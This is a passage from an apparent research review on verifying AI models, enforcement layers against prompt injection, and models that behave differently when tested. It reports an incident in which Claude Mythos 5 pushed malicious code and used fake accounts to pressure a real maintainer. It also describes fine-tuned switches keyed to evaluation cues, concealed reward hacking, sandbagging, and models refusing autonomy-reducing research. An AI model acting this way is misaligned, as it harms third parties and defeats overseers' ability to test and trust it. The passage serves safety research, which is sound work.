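Where both tools found a proof, VeryDiff was typically 15 times as fast as α,β-CROWN on the aircraft networks and over 300 times as fast on the particle networks. Little of the advantage on the aircraft networks comes from tracking differences, since VeryDiff did almost as well without it. Tracking differences matters most for the digit networks, which have 784 inputs, compared with 5 for the aircraft networks.

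There were few proofs for the particle networks mostly because the networks really did disagree. VeryDiff found a counterexample in 1,427 of the 1,600 queries and left 96 undecided. The particle networks had at most four hidden layers, with 20 to 80 units each. The largest networks in the study had three hidden layers of 1,024 units, or about 2.9 million parameters.

Tracking differences did not help VeryDiff prove plain Top-1 equivalence. It made the tool slower and reduced the number of proofs from 1,433 to 1,401 on one set of digit networks and from 895 to 885 on another. Top-1 equivalence must hold even when the top two classes nearly tie, and a bound on the difference between f and g may not settle those cases. For example, if a class leads the second-place class by 0.01 in f and the bound allows that lead to shrink by up to 0.3, the lead in g could be as low as −0.29, so the bound does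 not determine which class g ranks first.

Requiring a minimum confidence excludes them. A classifier's confidence in class i is e^(z_i) divided by the sum of e^(z_j) over all classes j, where z_j is the score of class j. If this confidence is at least δ, then (1 − δ)e^(z_i) ≥ δe^(z_j) for every other class j, which gives

z_i − z_j ≥ ln(δ / (1 − δ)).

For δ = 0.9, the lead is at least 2.2. If no score changes by more than 1 between f and g, the lead shrinks by at most 2, so g must choose the same class as f. For one pair of particle networks, VeryDiff proved agreement at δ = 0.9 in five minutes. Without tracking, it covered only 19% of the input region before the ten-minute limit.

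The gains shrink as the two networks' weights differ more and as the number of layers grows. The method therefore suits a lightly pruned or retrained copy much better than a model trained from scratch.

These proofs also usually assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, so a proof may not hold for the network as it runs. Teuber and colleagues point out that no available equivalence tool comes with a rigorous argument that rounding cannot invalidate its results.

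### How large the networks are

The annual competition shows what verifiers now attempt. Most of its problems concern one network, for example whether small changes to an image can change its classification. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, list these sizes, among others:

| Network | Parameters | Inputs |
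| --- | --- | --- |
| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | about 150,000 |
| Image generators | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 |
| Aircraft collision warnings | 13,000 | 5 |

These are the sizes of the problems the competition set, so they are an upper limit on what the tools proved. Some problems with large networks are also easy, such as the VGG-16 problems that allow only a single pixel to change. Transformers, the type of network behind language models, are harder to verify. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, explain that the designers of the vision transformers deliberately kept them small, with only two or three layers.

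The 2026 competition introduced a format for stating properties of several networks at once, which is needed to express equivalence. Some tools also offer a weaker guarantee for properties that are too hard to prove. For example, *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) adds a probabilistic mode based on conformal prediction.

For language models, verification has made more progress on the narrower question of whether two pieces of software run the same model correctly. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (Zhan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) compares implementations in two widely used software libraries, Transformers and vLLM. Its tool, Emerge, represents each implementation as a graph of operations. It starts by matching the inputs and weights, then works forward, merging operations it can show to be equivalent. In GPT-2, for example, one library stores a weight matrix with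 its rows and columns swapped, and Emerge finds a rule that relates the two versions.

Emerge detected 10 of 13 known bugs and 8 new problems that developers confirmed. Model size matters less here because both versions have the same weights and the same rules apply again in later layers. However, Emerge can check some rules only by random testing because the operations are too opaque to analyse, so a result of "equivalent" rests partly on proof and partly on testing.

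### Why these methods do not reach language-model agents

Size is the most obvious obstacle. A language model with 7 billion parameters is small by current standards, but it is about 50 times the size of VGG-16 and 90,000 times the size of the competition's larger vision transformer.

Sampling adds another difficulty, because small differences accumulate over a reply. Suppose a tool could prove that two models' scores for every possible next token are within 0.001 of each other. If the models sample in the standard way, the total variation distance between their next-token distributions is at most 0.0005. The hybrid argument then bounds the distance over a 200-token reply at 0.1, but over 2,000 tokens the bound reaches 1, which is the largest possible distance, so it is uninformative.

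This calculation also needs the bound on scores to hold after every possible history. An image verifier can cover all the images made by slightly varying each pixel of a photograph, but no comparable set contains everything a user might type. An agent's history also includes web pages, files and error messages, some of which depend on its own earlier actions. A proof about its behaviour over a whole task would need a mathematical model of everything that can send it text.

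The last obstacle is that someone must turn the specification's prose rules, such as "ask a clarifying question before deleting files", into exact definitions before a proof can begin. Developers could prove ε-equivalence of the models' scores without these definitions, but this test would reject replacement models whose outputs differ only in wording.

### Proving a property of the software around the model

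An agent can affect files, accounts and other people only through its tools, and ordinary software passes its requests to those tools. A developer can add an enforcement layer at that point, which checks each requested action and blocks any that would break a rule.

Let φ be a property of the sequence of executed actions, such as "no file is deleted unless the user has approved its deletion in a dialog box". The empty sequence satisfies φ. If the sequence so far satisfies φ, the layer executes the next action only if the longer sequence does too. By induction, every run satisfies φ. For any two models P and Q inside the layer, and any context K,

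P_K(φ) = Q_K(φ) = 1.

The proof does not use the models' weights, so it holds for models of any size, including models with undetectable backdoors. Agent B still tries to delete files without asking when it encounters its cue, but the layer blocks the attempt. The models can still differ in anything φ does not constrain, such as whether they finish the task.

The argument requires that no action can bypass the layer and that the layer can always determine whether an action would violate φ. The rules must also be the same for both models.

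#### Sapien

A fixed set of rules is too crude for a general-purpose assistant. The assistant should send money if the user asked it to pay a refund, but not if the user asked for a summary of the inbox. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, describe an enforcement layer from Google whose rules depend on the task. Before the agent starts, a language model uses the user's request and the tools' documentation to generate rules for which sequences of tool calls are allowed. The model is given no emails or web pages at this stage, so an attacker cannot use them to influence the rules. Ordinary code then checks every call against these rules.

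For the request "refund the person who sent me money last week", the rules can require the agent to list the transactions first, and then allow a payment only if its recipient and amount match a transaction from that week. If the user asks the agent to complete a to-do list on a web page, Sapien writes the remaining rules after the agent fetches the page.

To measure security, Tiffany and colleagues assumed that an attacker fully controlled the agent, and asked whether the rules allowed *any* sequence of calls that achieved the attacker's goal. This is close to asking whether all possible agents agree on not achieving it. The evaluation combined automatic checks, a search by another AI agent and human judgement, so not every attack counted as blocked has a formal proof behind it. The comparison is with a simple list of allowed tools for each task:

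| Benchmark | Attacks | Blocked by Sapien | Blocked by a list of allowed tools |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AgentDojo (short tasks), four models | 949 per model | 93–95% | 83–87% |
| Toolathlon (long tasks), Gemini 3.8 Flash | 212 | 65% | 32% |

On AgentDojo, agents inside Sapien completed only one to five fewer of the 97 tasks than unrestricted agents. On Toolathlon, the average task took 679 seconds instead of 548, mainly because the rules took time to write.

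In these experiments, the same model acted as the agent and wrote the rules. Replacing the model could therefore change the rules too, and the guarantee of agreement would no longer apply. To keep the guarantee, an engineer has to keep the rules fixed when changing the agent. Even then, the guarantee covers only the rules as written. If the generated rules allow writing to any file in a folder when the user meant one file, two agents can both obey them and treat the other files differently.

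#### Properties that Sapien cannot enforce

More than 80% of the attacks that Sapien failed to block depended on the meaning of text. For example, one attacker wanted a summary of interview feedback to turn a candidate's rejection into a strong recommendation. The agent had to write the summary anyway, and no simple rule can determine whether a summary is faithful. Sapien can use a language model to answer a narrow yes-or-no question about the text, but the text may mislead that model. Sapien also cannot control the agent's final reply to the user, because a reply is not a tool call.

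An enforcement layer can stop an action but cannot make one happen. An agent that gives up immediately never breaks a rule, so Sapien cannot enforce "delete the file if the user agrees". It also does not prevent leaks through side channels. A compromised agent could encode a secret in the timing or order of permitted calls.

The guarantee also depends on how specific the tools are. A call to a payment tool includes the recipient and the amount, which are easy to check. A tool that runs any Python program can have almost any effect, and predicting that effect from the program's text raises the halting problem again. For the Toolathlon tests, Tiffany and colleagues removed the Python tool from all the agents, including the unrestricted ones.

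## Experiments on models that behave differently when tested

Engineers still rely on tests for behaviour that an enforcement layer can't control. A test result carries over to use only if the policy behaves the same way in both settings, and it may not if its inputs contain some sign of which setting it is in. Evaluation awareness is the dependence of behaviour on such a sign, and it doesn't require anything like suspicion. Agent B's response to a folder name would count if the name appeared in users' folders but not in testers' folders.

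### Policies that a test cannot separate

*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) treats testing as an inference problem. A test protocol E, such as a benchmark or a red-teaming exercise, can produce only a finite set of histories, H_E. A policy gives the probability π(a | h, z) of each action a after a history h, where z is a signal correlated with the protocol. The signal can be an explicit statement, such as "You are currently being evaluated", or an incidental feature, such as the formatting of a prompt.

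A policy is evaluation-aware if its actions depend on a signal that it is being tested. This definition covers both a brittle model that gets confused when a familiar format is missing and a model that pursues one objective when the signal is present and another when it is absent. If the signal is always present, a tester who sees only behaviour can't tell the two apart.

Policies that produce the same distribution of test results form a class, and the most a test can do is identify the class. More runs under the same protocol give a more precise estimate of what the members have in common, but they never split the class. Santos-Grueiro's Theorem 1 makes three assumptions:

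1. *Finite evaluation.* The tester observes behaviour only on the histories in H_E.
2. *Conditional expressivity.* The possible policies include some whose actions depend on z.
3. *Latent divergence.* Two different policies coincide on H_E and diverge on histories outside it.

No behavioural test that stays within E can distinguish those two policies. The probability of a tested history is the product of the tester's input probabilities and the policy's action probabilities, averaged over the signals that occur during testing. The inputs and signals come from the protocol, so they are the same for both policies, and the action probabilities agree by assumption. Every tested history therefore has the same probability under both policies. Any score a tester could compute from the histories then has the same distribution under both, so the distinguishing advantage is exactly zero.

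The obvious criticism is that latent divergence already assumes two policies that coincide on everything the tester can observe, so it follows trivially that the tester can't distinguish them. The proof also doesn't depend on the signal z. It would hold equally for two policies that ignore z and differ only on an untested topic.

Santos-Grueiro presents the result as conditional and illustrative, and says that it is "not intended as a universal impossibility result". That is a fair reply, but experiments are still needed to show whether real models have counterparts that behave well only in tests. The result assumes that such counterparts exist, which is not always true. For example, no faulty deterministic machine with at most m states passes the W-method's finite test suite. Santos-Grueiro accepts that severe limits on the possible policies, such as allowing only linear or memoryless ones,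 could make identification possible, but argues that large language models have no such limits.

### A bound on the gap between test and deployment

An agent can behave differently in test and deployment only to the extent that it can tell them apart. Santos-Grueiro turns this into a bound. Let R be the regime, either test or deployment with probability ½ each, let Z be everything the agent observes, and let A be its action. The mutual information I(Z; R), shortened to I below, measures how much Z reduces the uncertainty about R. Using natural logarithms, I is measured in nats and equals ln 2, or about 0.693 nats, when Z fully reveals the regime. P_E and P_D are the distributions of actions in test and deployment, and V is the total variation distance between them.

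The regime can influence the action only through what the agent observes. By the data-processing inequality, the action therefore carries no more information about the regime than the observations do, so I(A; R) ≤ I. Since the two regimes are equally likely,

I(A; R) = ½ KL(P_E ‖ M) + ½ KL(P_D ‖ M),

where M is the average of P_E and P_D, and KL(P ‖ M) is the sum of P(x) ln(P(x)/M(x)) over all actions x. Pinsker's inequality states that KL(P ‖ M) is at least twice the square of the total variation distance between P and M. M lies halfway between the two distributions, at distance V/2 from each, so both KL terms are at least 2(V/2)² = V²/2. Their average is too, which gives V²/2 ≤ I, or

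V ≤ √(2I).

If the agent has I = 0.005 nats of information about its regime, then V ≤ √0.01 = 0.1, so no action or set of actions can be more than ten percentage points more likely in deployment than in testing.

A bound of ten percentage points is loose for a rare failure, because it would allow an agent that deletes files without asking in 0.1% of tests to do so in 10% of real tasks. Leaked information also accumulates over a long task. If every message independently leaks 0.005 nats, 100 messages can leak up to 0.5 nats, at which point the bound reaches 1 and no longer limits the difference in behaviour.

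A simpler bound on V, never looser than the information bound, is the total variation distance between what the agent observes in the two regimes. V cannot exceed this distance because processing the observations never increases it. If agent B's cue occurs in 1 of 1,000 deployed tasks and in no test task, this distance is 0.001, while the information bound is 0.026. Both figures are averages over tasks, so agent B's behaviour can still change completely on the one task that contains the cue.

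To apply either bound to a real product, an engineer would need to know how much the agent's whole input reveals about the regime. Training a classifier to guess the regime gives only a minimum. If the classifier is right 55% of the time, the regimes are at least 0.1 apart, but a better classifier, or the agent itself, might detect a larger difference.

### A gridworld with guardrails

Santos-Grueiro illustrates the theorem with a simulated agent that must cross a 10 × 10 grid containing deadly lava. In the test layouts, visible guardrails always surround the bridge. In deployment they are present only half the time, although the lava is just as deadly. One policy avoids the lava in every layout. A conditional policy, which also tries to minimise its number of steps, takes the safe path where guardrails are dense and a risky shortcut where they are not. Each policy ran for 100,000 episodes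 in each regime:

| Policy | Failure rate in tests | Failure rate in deployment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always avoids lava | 0.009% | 0.024% |
| Depends on guardrails | 0.008% | 48.381% |

The conditional policy failed eight times in 100,000 test runs and the other policy failed nine times, so the conditional one looked marginally safer. The usual 95% bound puts its failure rate under test conditions below about 0.014%, but its rate in deployment is more than 3,000 times as high. The statistics are correct, but they apply only to layouts generated as in the tests, which always include the guardrails.

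The example also tests the bounds. If the guardrails are the only clue to the regime, the agent has about 0.216 nats of information and V is at most 0.66. The simpler bound is 0.5, because half of the deployed layouts lack the guardrails that every test layout has. The conditional policy's failure rate rises by 0.484, just below the simpler bound.

### A language model trained to switch

Santos-Grueiro built a policy with a hidden switch by training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model. This was a response to the objection that training favours simple policies, and that a policy with a hidden switch is more complicated than one without. Each training example placed one of two fixed introductions before a user's prompt. The correct output was the label REFUSE after the introduction that announced an evaluation, and COMPLY after the one that announced deployment. The labels stood in for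 two ways of behaving, so the experiment needed no harmful text.

A single pass over about 1,500 examples was enough to train the model to behave differently when tested. On new prompts with the introductions used in training, the model chose the right label 100% of the time in both settings. A tester who used only the evaluation introduction could not have distinguished it from a model that always refuses.

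This shows that ordinary fine-tuning can make a model switch between behaviours when someone labels the examples for that purpose, as with planted backdoors. It is much weaker evidence about training in which nobody intends that result.

Santos-Grueiro then reworded the introductions while keeping their meaning. Over 2,880 cases, the model gave the intended label only 15.9% of the time:

| Reworded introduction | REFUSE | COMPLY | Neither label | Total |
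| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evaluation | 458 | 0 | 982 | 1,440 |
| Deployment | 501 | 1 | 938 | 1,440 |

Santos-Grueiro calls the drop from 100% to 15.9% a "policy risk gap" of 0.84, and takes it as further evidence that we can infer little about the underlying policy from its passing a test under one wording.

The counts also support a more encouraging reading, that the model did not switch to its deployment policy under new wordings. Nearly four-fifths of the errors are outputs with no label, and the model refused at almost the same rate whichever setting the introduction described (32% and 35%). It had stopped telling the settings apart, because it had learned to respond to two particular pieces of text rather than to their meaning.

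A tester could easily expose a switch this narrow by varying the wording of the evaluation introduction. Refusals would fall from 100% to 32%, showing that they depended on the wording. In the theorem's terms, the rewordings add histories to H_E, and on the larger set the switching model no longer coincides with a model that always refuses.

Varying the cue has limits. None of the 1,440 reworded evaluation introductions produced the label COMPLY, so the tester would have learned that the behaviour was fragile but not what the other behaviour was. A harmless model fine-tuned on one fixed introduction might also lose its output format when the introduction is reworded. A model trained on hundreds of different introductions would probably have learned a broader switch that survives rewording. I expect the broader kind to matter more in practice, since large models are exposed to signs of testing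 in many forms.

### How testers measure awareness

Testers of a frontier model (one of the most capable available) don't know whether some cue would change its behaviour, or which cue would do so. They can start by measuring whether the model recognises tests. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates such models, published a study of this kind, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave four models the role of research assistant inside an AI company and asked them to help with safety research, which they could have sabotaged by quietly doing it badly. Another language model played the human users, made up the results of the tools, and could roll the conversation back to try a different approach.

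The study measured awareness in two ways. *Unprompted* awareness is how often a model mentions in its reasoning or output that it might be in a test. *Prompted* awareness is how well it can identify a test when asked. To measure this, the researchers either showed the model two transcripts and asked which was more likely to come from a test, or let it finish a run and then asked whether the run had been a test.

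Both prompted methods need examples of real use, which Souly and colleagues took from their own institute's logs of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They also summarised the tasks in these logs and reran them in the simulated environment. Because the tasks are the same, any remaining clue that a run is simulated, such as an implausible tool result, has to come from the environment.

On these everyday tasks, most models did worse than chance at identifying the simulated transcript. The most accurate, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time. Style may partly explain this result, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced all the real transcripts, while each model produced the simulated ones it judged. The sabotage scenarios were easier to identify, and every model tested in this way judged them more test-like than the real logs.

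A clue that comes from the task doesn't necessarily invalidate a test. If an AI company really asked its model to help make a successor less inclined to preserve itself, the model might suspect a test then too, in which case its behaviour in the simulation would still be representative. Clues from the test environment are a bigger problem because they are absent from real use.

The two measures can also move in opposite directions. Without written reasoning, the pre-release Opus 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 12.7% of cases, compared with 26.5% for Sonnet 4.5. With written reasoning, the figures were 17.1% and 36.3%. Yet on some tasks Opus 4.5 was two to three percentage points better than Sonnet 4.5 at identifying tests when asked.

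Souly and colleagues found no sabotage by any of the four models. An automated judge flagged some runs, but the researchers checked a subset by hand and found only false alarms. The pre-release Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 often refused to take part, especially in research that would reduce a model's autonomy, and a refusal doesn't show how well the model would have done the work. The researchers also acknowledge that a model might sabotage research only when it is highly confident that nobody will catch it, and a scenario that the model can recognise as a test is unlikely to reveal such behaviour.

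### When training changes what testers see

Counting mentions is reliable only if a model's written reasoning is a fair record of what drives its behaviour, and training can make that record less accurate. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, published in October 2026, describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally covered the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

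A tester who counted only open discussion would have reported a large improvement. But training had targeted open discussion itself, so the model improved on that measure without a matching improvement in what it did. Google cites the episode as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Similarly, if training discouraged a model from writing "this may be a test", the unprompted measure of evaluation awareness would fall whether or not the model still recognised tests.

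### A real attack, replayed

In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 mistakenly treated real people as part of a test. UK AISI had given the model a capture-the-flag exercise, in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The model had access to the real internet, and its usual cyber safeguards were off. It submitted malicious code to an unrelated software project, then created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of the 43 runs.

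During the attack, Mythos 5 referred to its targets as "personas". In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident to test whether the model attacked because it believed its targets were simulated. On long tasks, an agent periodically replaces its transcript with a summary and continues from there. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person, unrelated to the exercise, and that the internet was real. From each edited summary, they either let the model continue for up to 50 turns with simulated tools or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

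Both paths started from the same saved state, as in the copying tests of process theory, but gave different results. With about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16 additions, it still attacked in every run. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Mythos 5 was an extreme case, but six of the seven models in this experiment frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the mismatch was clear in just three models (Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5). Still, two models that give identical answers to questions about a rule may differ widely in how often they break it, so a questionnaire can't replace testing models on the task itself.

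The models often gave bad reasons for their conclusions. For example, Mythos 5 inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such assistants. Järviniemi and colleagues compiled 15 types of clearly invalid justification. Every one they observed supported the conclusion that would let the model continue, namely that the maintainer was simulated. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that it comes from training that rewards completing tasks, though they describe their evidence for this as indirect.

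### Two suspicions with opposite effects

Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated cybersecurity exercises to find out how common the behaviour was. In each exercise, a model could attack someone outside it. They distinguished two suspicions a model might form. If it suspects that its targets are simulated, it may attack more freely than it would in reality, so the test overstates the danger. If it suspects that someone is testing its conduct, it may behave better than usual, so the test understates the danger.

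The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code, how often its reasoning stated that the results of its tools were fabricated, and the main reason it gave when it stopped short of an attack:

| Model | Tried to deliver an attack | Stated that tool results were fabricated | Main reason for stopping |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos 5 | 60% | under 10% | Practical barriers |
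| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 89% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | under 10% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 24% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 5 | 1% | under 10% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | under 10% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | under 10% | Harmful or out of scope |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | under 10% | Practical barriers |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score, but their reasons suggest that they are not equivalent. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because an attack looked too difficult, so it might well attack if attacking were easier. GPT-6 Astra's 32% is hard to interpret because it nearly always concluded that its tool results were fake. Even if they were, its attacks still went outside the limits of the exercise.

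The fall from 60% for Mythos 5 to almost nothing for Anthropic's newer models may mean that the newer models are better behaved or that they are better at noticing tests, and Järviniemi and colleagues can't say which. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in a test of its alignment, meaning whether it acts as its developers intend, in only 2% of runs. When the researchers asked it afterwards about the purpose of the exercise, it identified a test of alignment 45% of the time. The newer models were much more aware on both measures.

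Anthropic, which had separately studied earlier incidents of its own, reported that biased reasoning had decreased across its models over time and suggested that updated training environments were the reason. This is compatible with AISI's position. AISI does not deny that training helped, but argues that a low attack rate in these tests can't establish that it did. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) nevertheless presents the two organisations as disagreeing.

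Bad behaviour in a simulation is easier to interpret. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating it as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation, because in July a model wrongly expressed the belief that real people were simulated.

### Recognising a test and acting on it

A model can recognise every test and behave no differently. Recognition distorts a test result only if the model also acts on it, and a little algebra separates the two. Suppose that a model faces the same tasks in testing and in use, and that it believes it is in a test with probability r in testing and s in use. Let m₁ be its rate of misconduct when it believes this and m₀ its rate when it does not. Then

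misconduct in use − misconduct in tests = (r − s)(m₀ − m₁).

The gap is zero if the model forms the belief equally often in both settings (r = s) or if the belief does not affect its behaviour (m₀ = m₁). Measures of awareness provide information only about r and s, not about m₀ and m₁.

Sorting test runs by whether the model mentioned a test can give misleading estimates of m₀ and m₁, because a model may recognise a test without saying so, and the scenarios that most resemble tests may also tempt it most. A better experiment keeps the task fixed and changes only the evidence about the setting. The replays of the July incident did this, and Mythos 5's stated beliefs changed while its rate of attack did not. By contrast, Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that Opus 5.5 held back partly because it was aware of being tested. Their suspicion comes from reading its reasoning, which can't establish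 cause and effect.

OpenAI's latest flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, performed similarly to its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on most alignment tests, but it showed more signs of detecting that it was being tested. These findings come from OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as summarised by Mowshowitz (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

A new model that recognises more tests can score the same as an old one but behave worse in deployment. As a hypothetical example, suppose that the old model recognises 50% of tests and the new one 80%, that neither misbehaves when it recognises a test, and that each misbehaves in 1% of all tests. The old model then misbehaves in 2% of the tests it doesn't recognise, and the new model in 5%. If neither model mistakes real use for a test, these are also their rates in deployment. If instead recognising a test doesn't change either model's behaviour, both misbehave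 in 1% of real tasks, and the equal scores correctly reflect equal behaviour. More signs of awareness are compatible with either case.

Mowshowitz expects that, without a change of course, future Astra models will always be aware that they are being tested. Then r would equal 1, and m₀ would not affect the test results, however many runs the tester did. The tester would have to remove the cues, train the model so that it does not learn which regime it is in, or look for signs in its internal activity that it recognises the test.

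## Measurements inside the model

If two policies behave identically in every context, differences between their internals have no effect on their users. Internal evidence is still useful because testers never see every context. A model normally has the same weights in testing and in use, so measurements of its internals might help predict its behaviour in untested contexts.

A tester can learn less from a model's internal activity if the relevant mechanism is inactive during tests. Agent B, for example, reacts to a folder name. If no test task contains that name, Agent B's activity in tests may look just like the ideal agent's, and the tester would have to find the mechanism in the weights. Test recognition is easier to detect because the tests contain the cues that trigger it.

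### Probes and steering

As a language model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers, often thousands, for every token. These are the model's activations. A probe is a simple classifier that uses activations to predict some fact about a run.

To build a probe for evaluation awareness, a researcher can give a model many prompts that say "You are talking to a real user" and many that say "You are talking to an AI evaluator". Averaging the activations within each group gives two vectors, μ_use and μ_test, and their difference is

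w = μ_test − μ_use.

For a new run with activations h, the probe computes the score w · h by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. A high score means the activations resemble those from the evaluator prompts.

Steering changes the activations during a run by replacing h with h + cw. A positive c pushes the model towards treating the conversation as a test, and a negative c pushes it away. Unlike a probe, which can only find a correlation, steering tests whether changing the activations changes behaviour.

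*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) describes a case from Anthropic's evaluation of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on the company's existing tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. When researchers subtracted a vector for evaluation awareness, the rate rose to about 8%.

Steering therefore gives an estimate of how a model behaves when it does not believe it is in a test, which measures of awareness alone can't provide. The estimate is rough because the steered model is a different policy from the one users get. The 8% figure may be too low if the subtraction removed only part of the model's awareness, or too high if it also disturbed the model in other ways. Steering with random vectors of the same length helps to measure that disturbance.

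### Audits of models with planted secrets

Researchers can check whether internal access helps by planting a problem in a model and asking investigators to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how its work is scored, and to conceal that objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three found the hidden objective, according to *AuditBench*. In a later exercise by Jordan Taylor and colleagues, black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed.

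Four teams are too few to measure how much any one kind of access contributes, and a team that has learned the answer can't repeat the exercise. AuditBench replaces the human teams with an AI agent, which can repeat it as often as needed. Its 56 models cover 14 hidden behaviours. The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, with example conversations or with documents describing the behaviour, and then used lighter or stronger training to stop the model from disclosing it.

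The investigator ran on Claude Haiku 4.5 and ended each investigation with ten guesses, of which one had to be right. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools:

| Tools in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| None | 35.5% |
| Model continues raw text, with varied prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Model writes the user's next message, with varied prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
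| Investigator writes the start of the reply, with varied prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools are all black-box. Without the helper model, they did no better than ordinary chat, so most of the gain came from trying a wider range of prompts.

Whether white-box tools helped depended on how the researchers had trained the model. On models trained on documents and given the lighter training against confession, five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. An auditor of a real model doesn't know which of these two groups the model resembles more.

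One of the 14 behaviours works like agent B's. The model gives only positive feedback to people who say they are researchers at Anthropic and behaves normally with everyone else. No white-box tool helped the investigator find this behaviour. Asking the model to write the user's messages revealed it in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another, because the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The tools that read activations used 50 generic prompts, which probably didn't include the cue, so they may have had little to detect.

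A tool can find useful evidence and still have a low success rate, because the investigator may not act on it. On a model that cheated at programming problems by hard-coding the expected answers, one tool pointed to features for competitive programming, but the investigator went on asking generic questions about puzzles and code. Steering models towards honesty often made them admit to faults they did not have, and the investigator followed these false leads. AuditBench predicts that more capable agents will make better use of the same tools.

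They also warn that planted behaviours may be unusually easy to find, because narrow fine-tuning changes a small and readable part of a model's activity. A fault that develops throughout ordinary training may be more diffuse. The success rates are therefore useful for comparing tools on these models, but they don't give the probability that an audit of a commercial model would find a hidden fault.

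### A model that marks the tests it recognises

A model may be able to recognise many more tests than it mentions. In tests by UK AISI, Claude Opus 4.5 identified evaluations 12.5% of the time when asked afterwards, and its successor, Opus 4.6, did so 45.5% of the time. But Opus 4.5 raised the possibility unprompted in 11.0% of runs, and Opus 4.6 did so in only 2.3%.

In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) cite these figures as a reason to look for awareness in activations. To check whether a method can detect it, they needed to know in which runs a model had recognised a test. They therefore built a model organism, a model trained to have a property that researchers want to study.

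Researchers trained Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, on 164,470 invented documents about a company whose "X100" models add the sign § to an answer whenever they believe someone is evaluating them. Further training taught the model to stop discussing tests or the sign in its written reasoning. The researchers could then use the sign in the final answer as a label for when the model believed it was being evaluated, even though its reasoning mostly didn't mention this.

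To check the label, Donnelly and colleagues told the model that it was an X100 model and varied what else they told it. The table shows how often it produced the sign:

| Prompts | Told nothing more | Told it was being evaluated | Told it was not being evaluated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 99.7% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| Harmful requests (HarmBench) | 5.0% | 94.3% | 0.0% |
| Real users' conversations (WildChat) | 14.8% | 62.1% | 0.2% |

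The sign depends on what information the model has been given about evaluation. Without any, the sign mainly reflects whether a prompt looks like an exam question. Across prompts, the sign's rank correlation was 0.42 with the original model's remarks that it was facing a test question, and −0.09 with its remarks that the request was meant to evaluate it. Simulated agent tasks rarely produced the sign, even when the model had information that it was being evaluated. The organism is therefore a poor stand-in for a model that treats a prompt as a possible safety test.

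#### Reading the activations

Donnelly and colleagues then tried to predict the sign from activations recorded before it appeared. They built every method on the original model, so none could learn what the sign meant. An auditor of a real model likewise has no labels for unspoken awareness.

They scored each method by the probability that a run with the sign ranks above a run without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1. These are the median scores over four sets of prompts, with activations taken just before the model began to reason:

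| Method | How it works | Best median score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear probe | Classifies the activations | 0.66 |
| Jacobian lens | Translates activations into words the model is inclined to produce | 0.72 |
| Activation oracle | A copy of the model, trained to answer questions about activations | 0.63 |

Each score is from the best of at least ten variants, which makes the methods look somewhat better than they are. On one of the four sets, all three methods scored close to chance. On another, nearly all the variation in the sign could be predicted from whether the prompt began with "Answer" or "Make", so a method could score well there just by detecting the first word.

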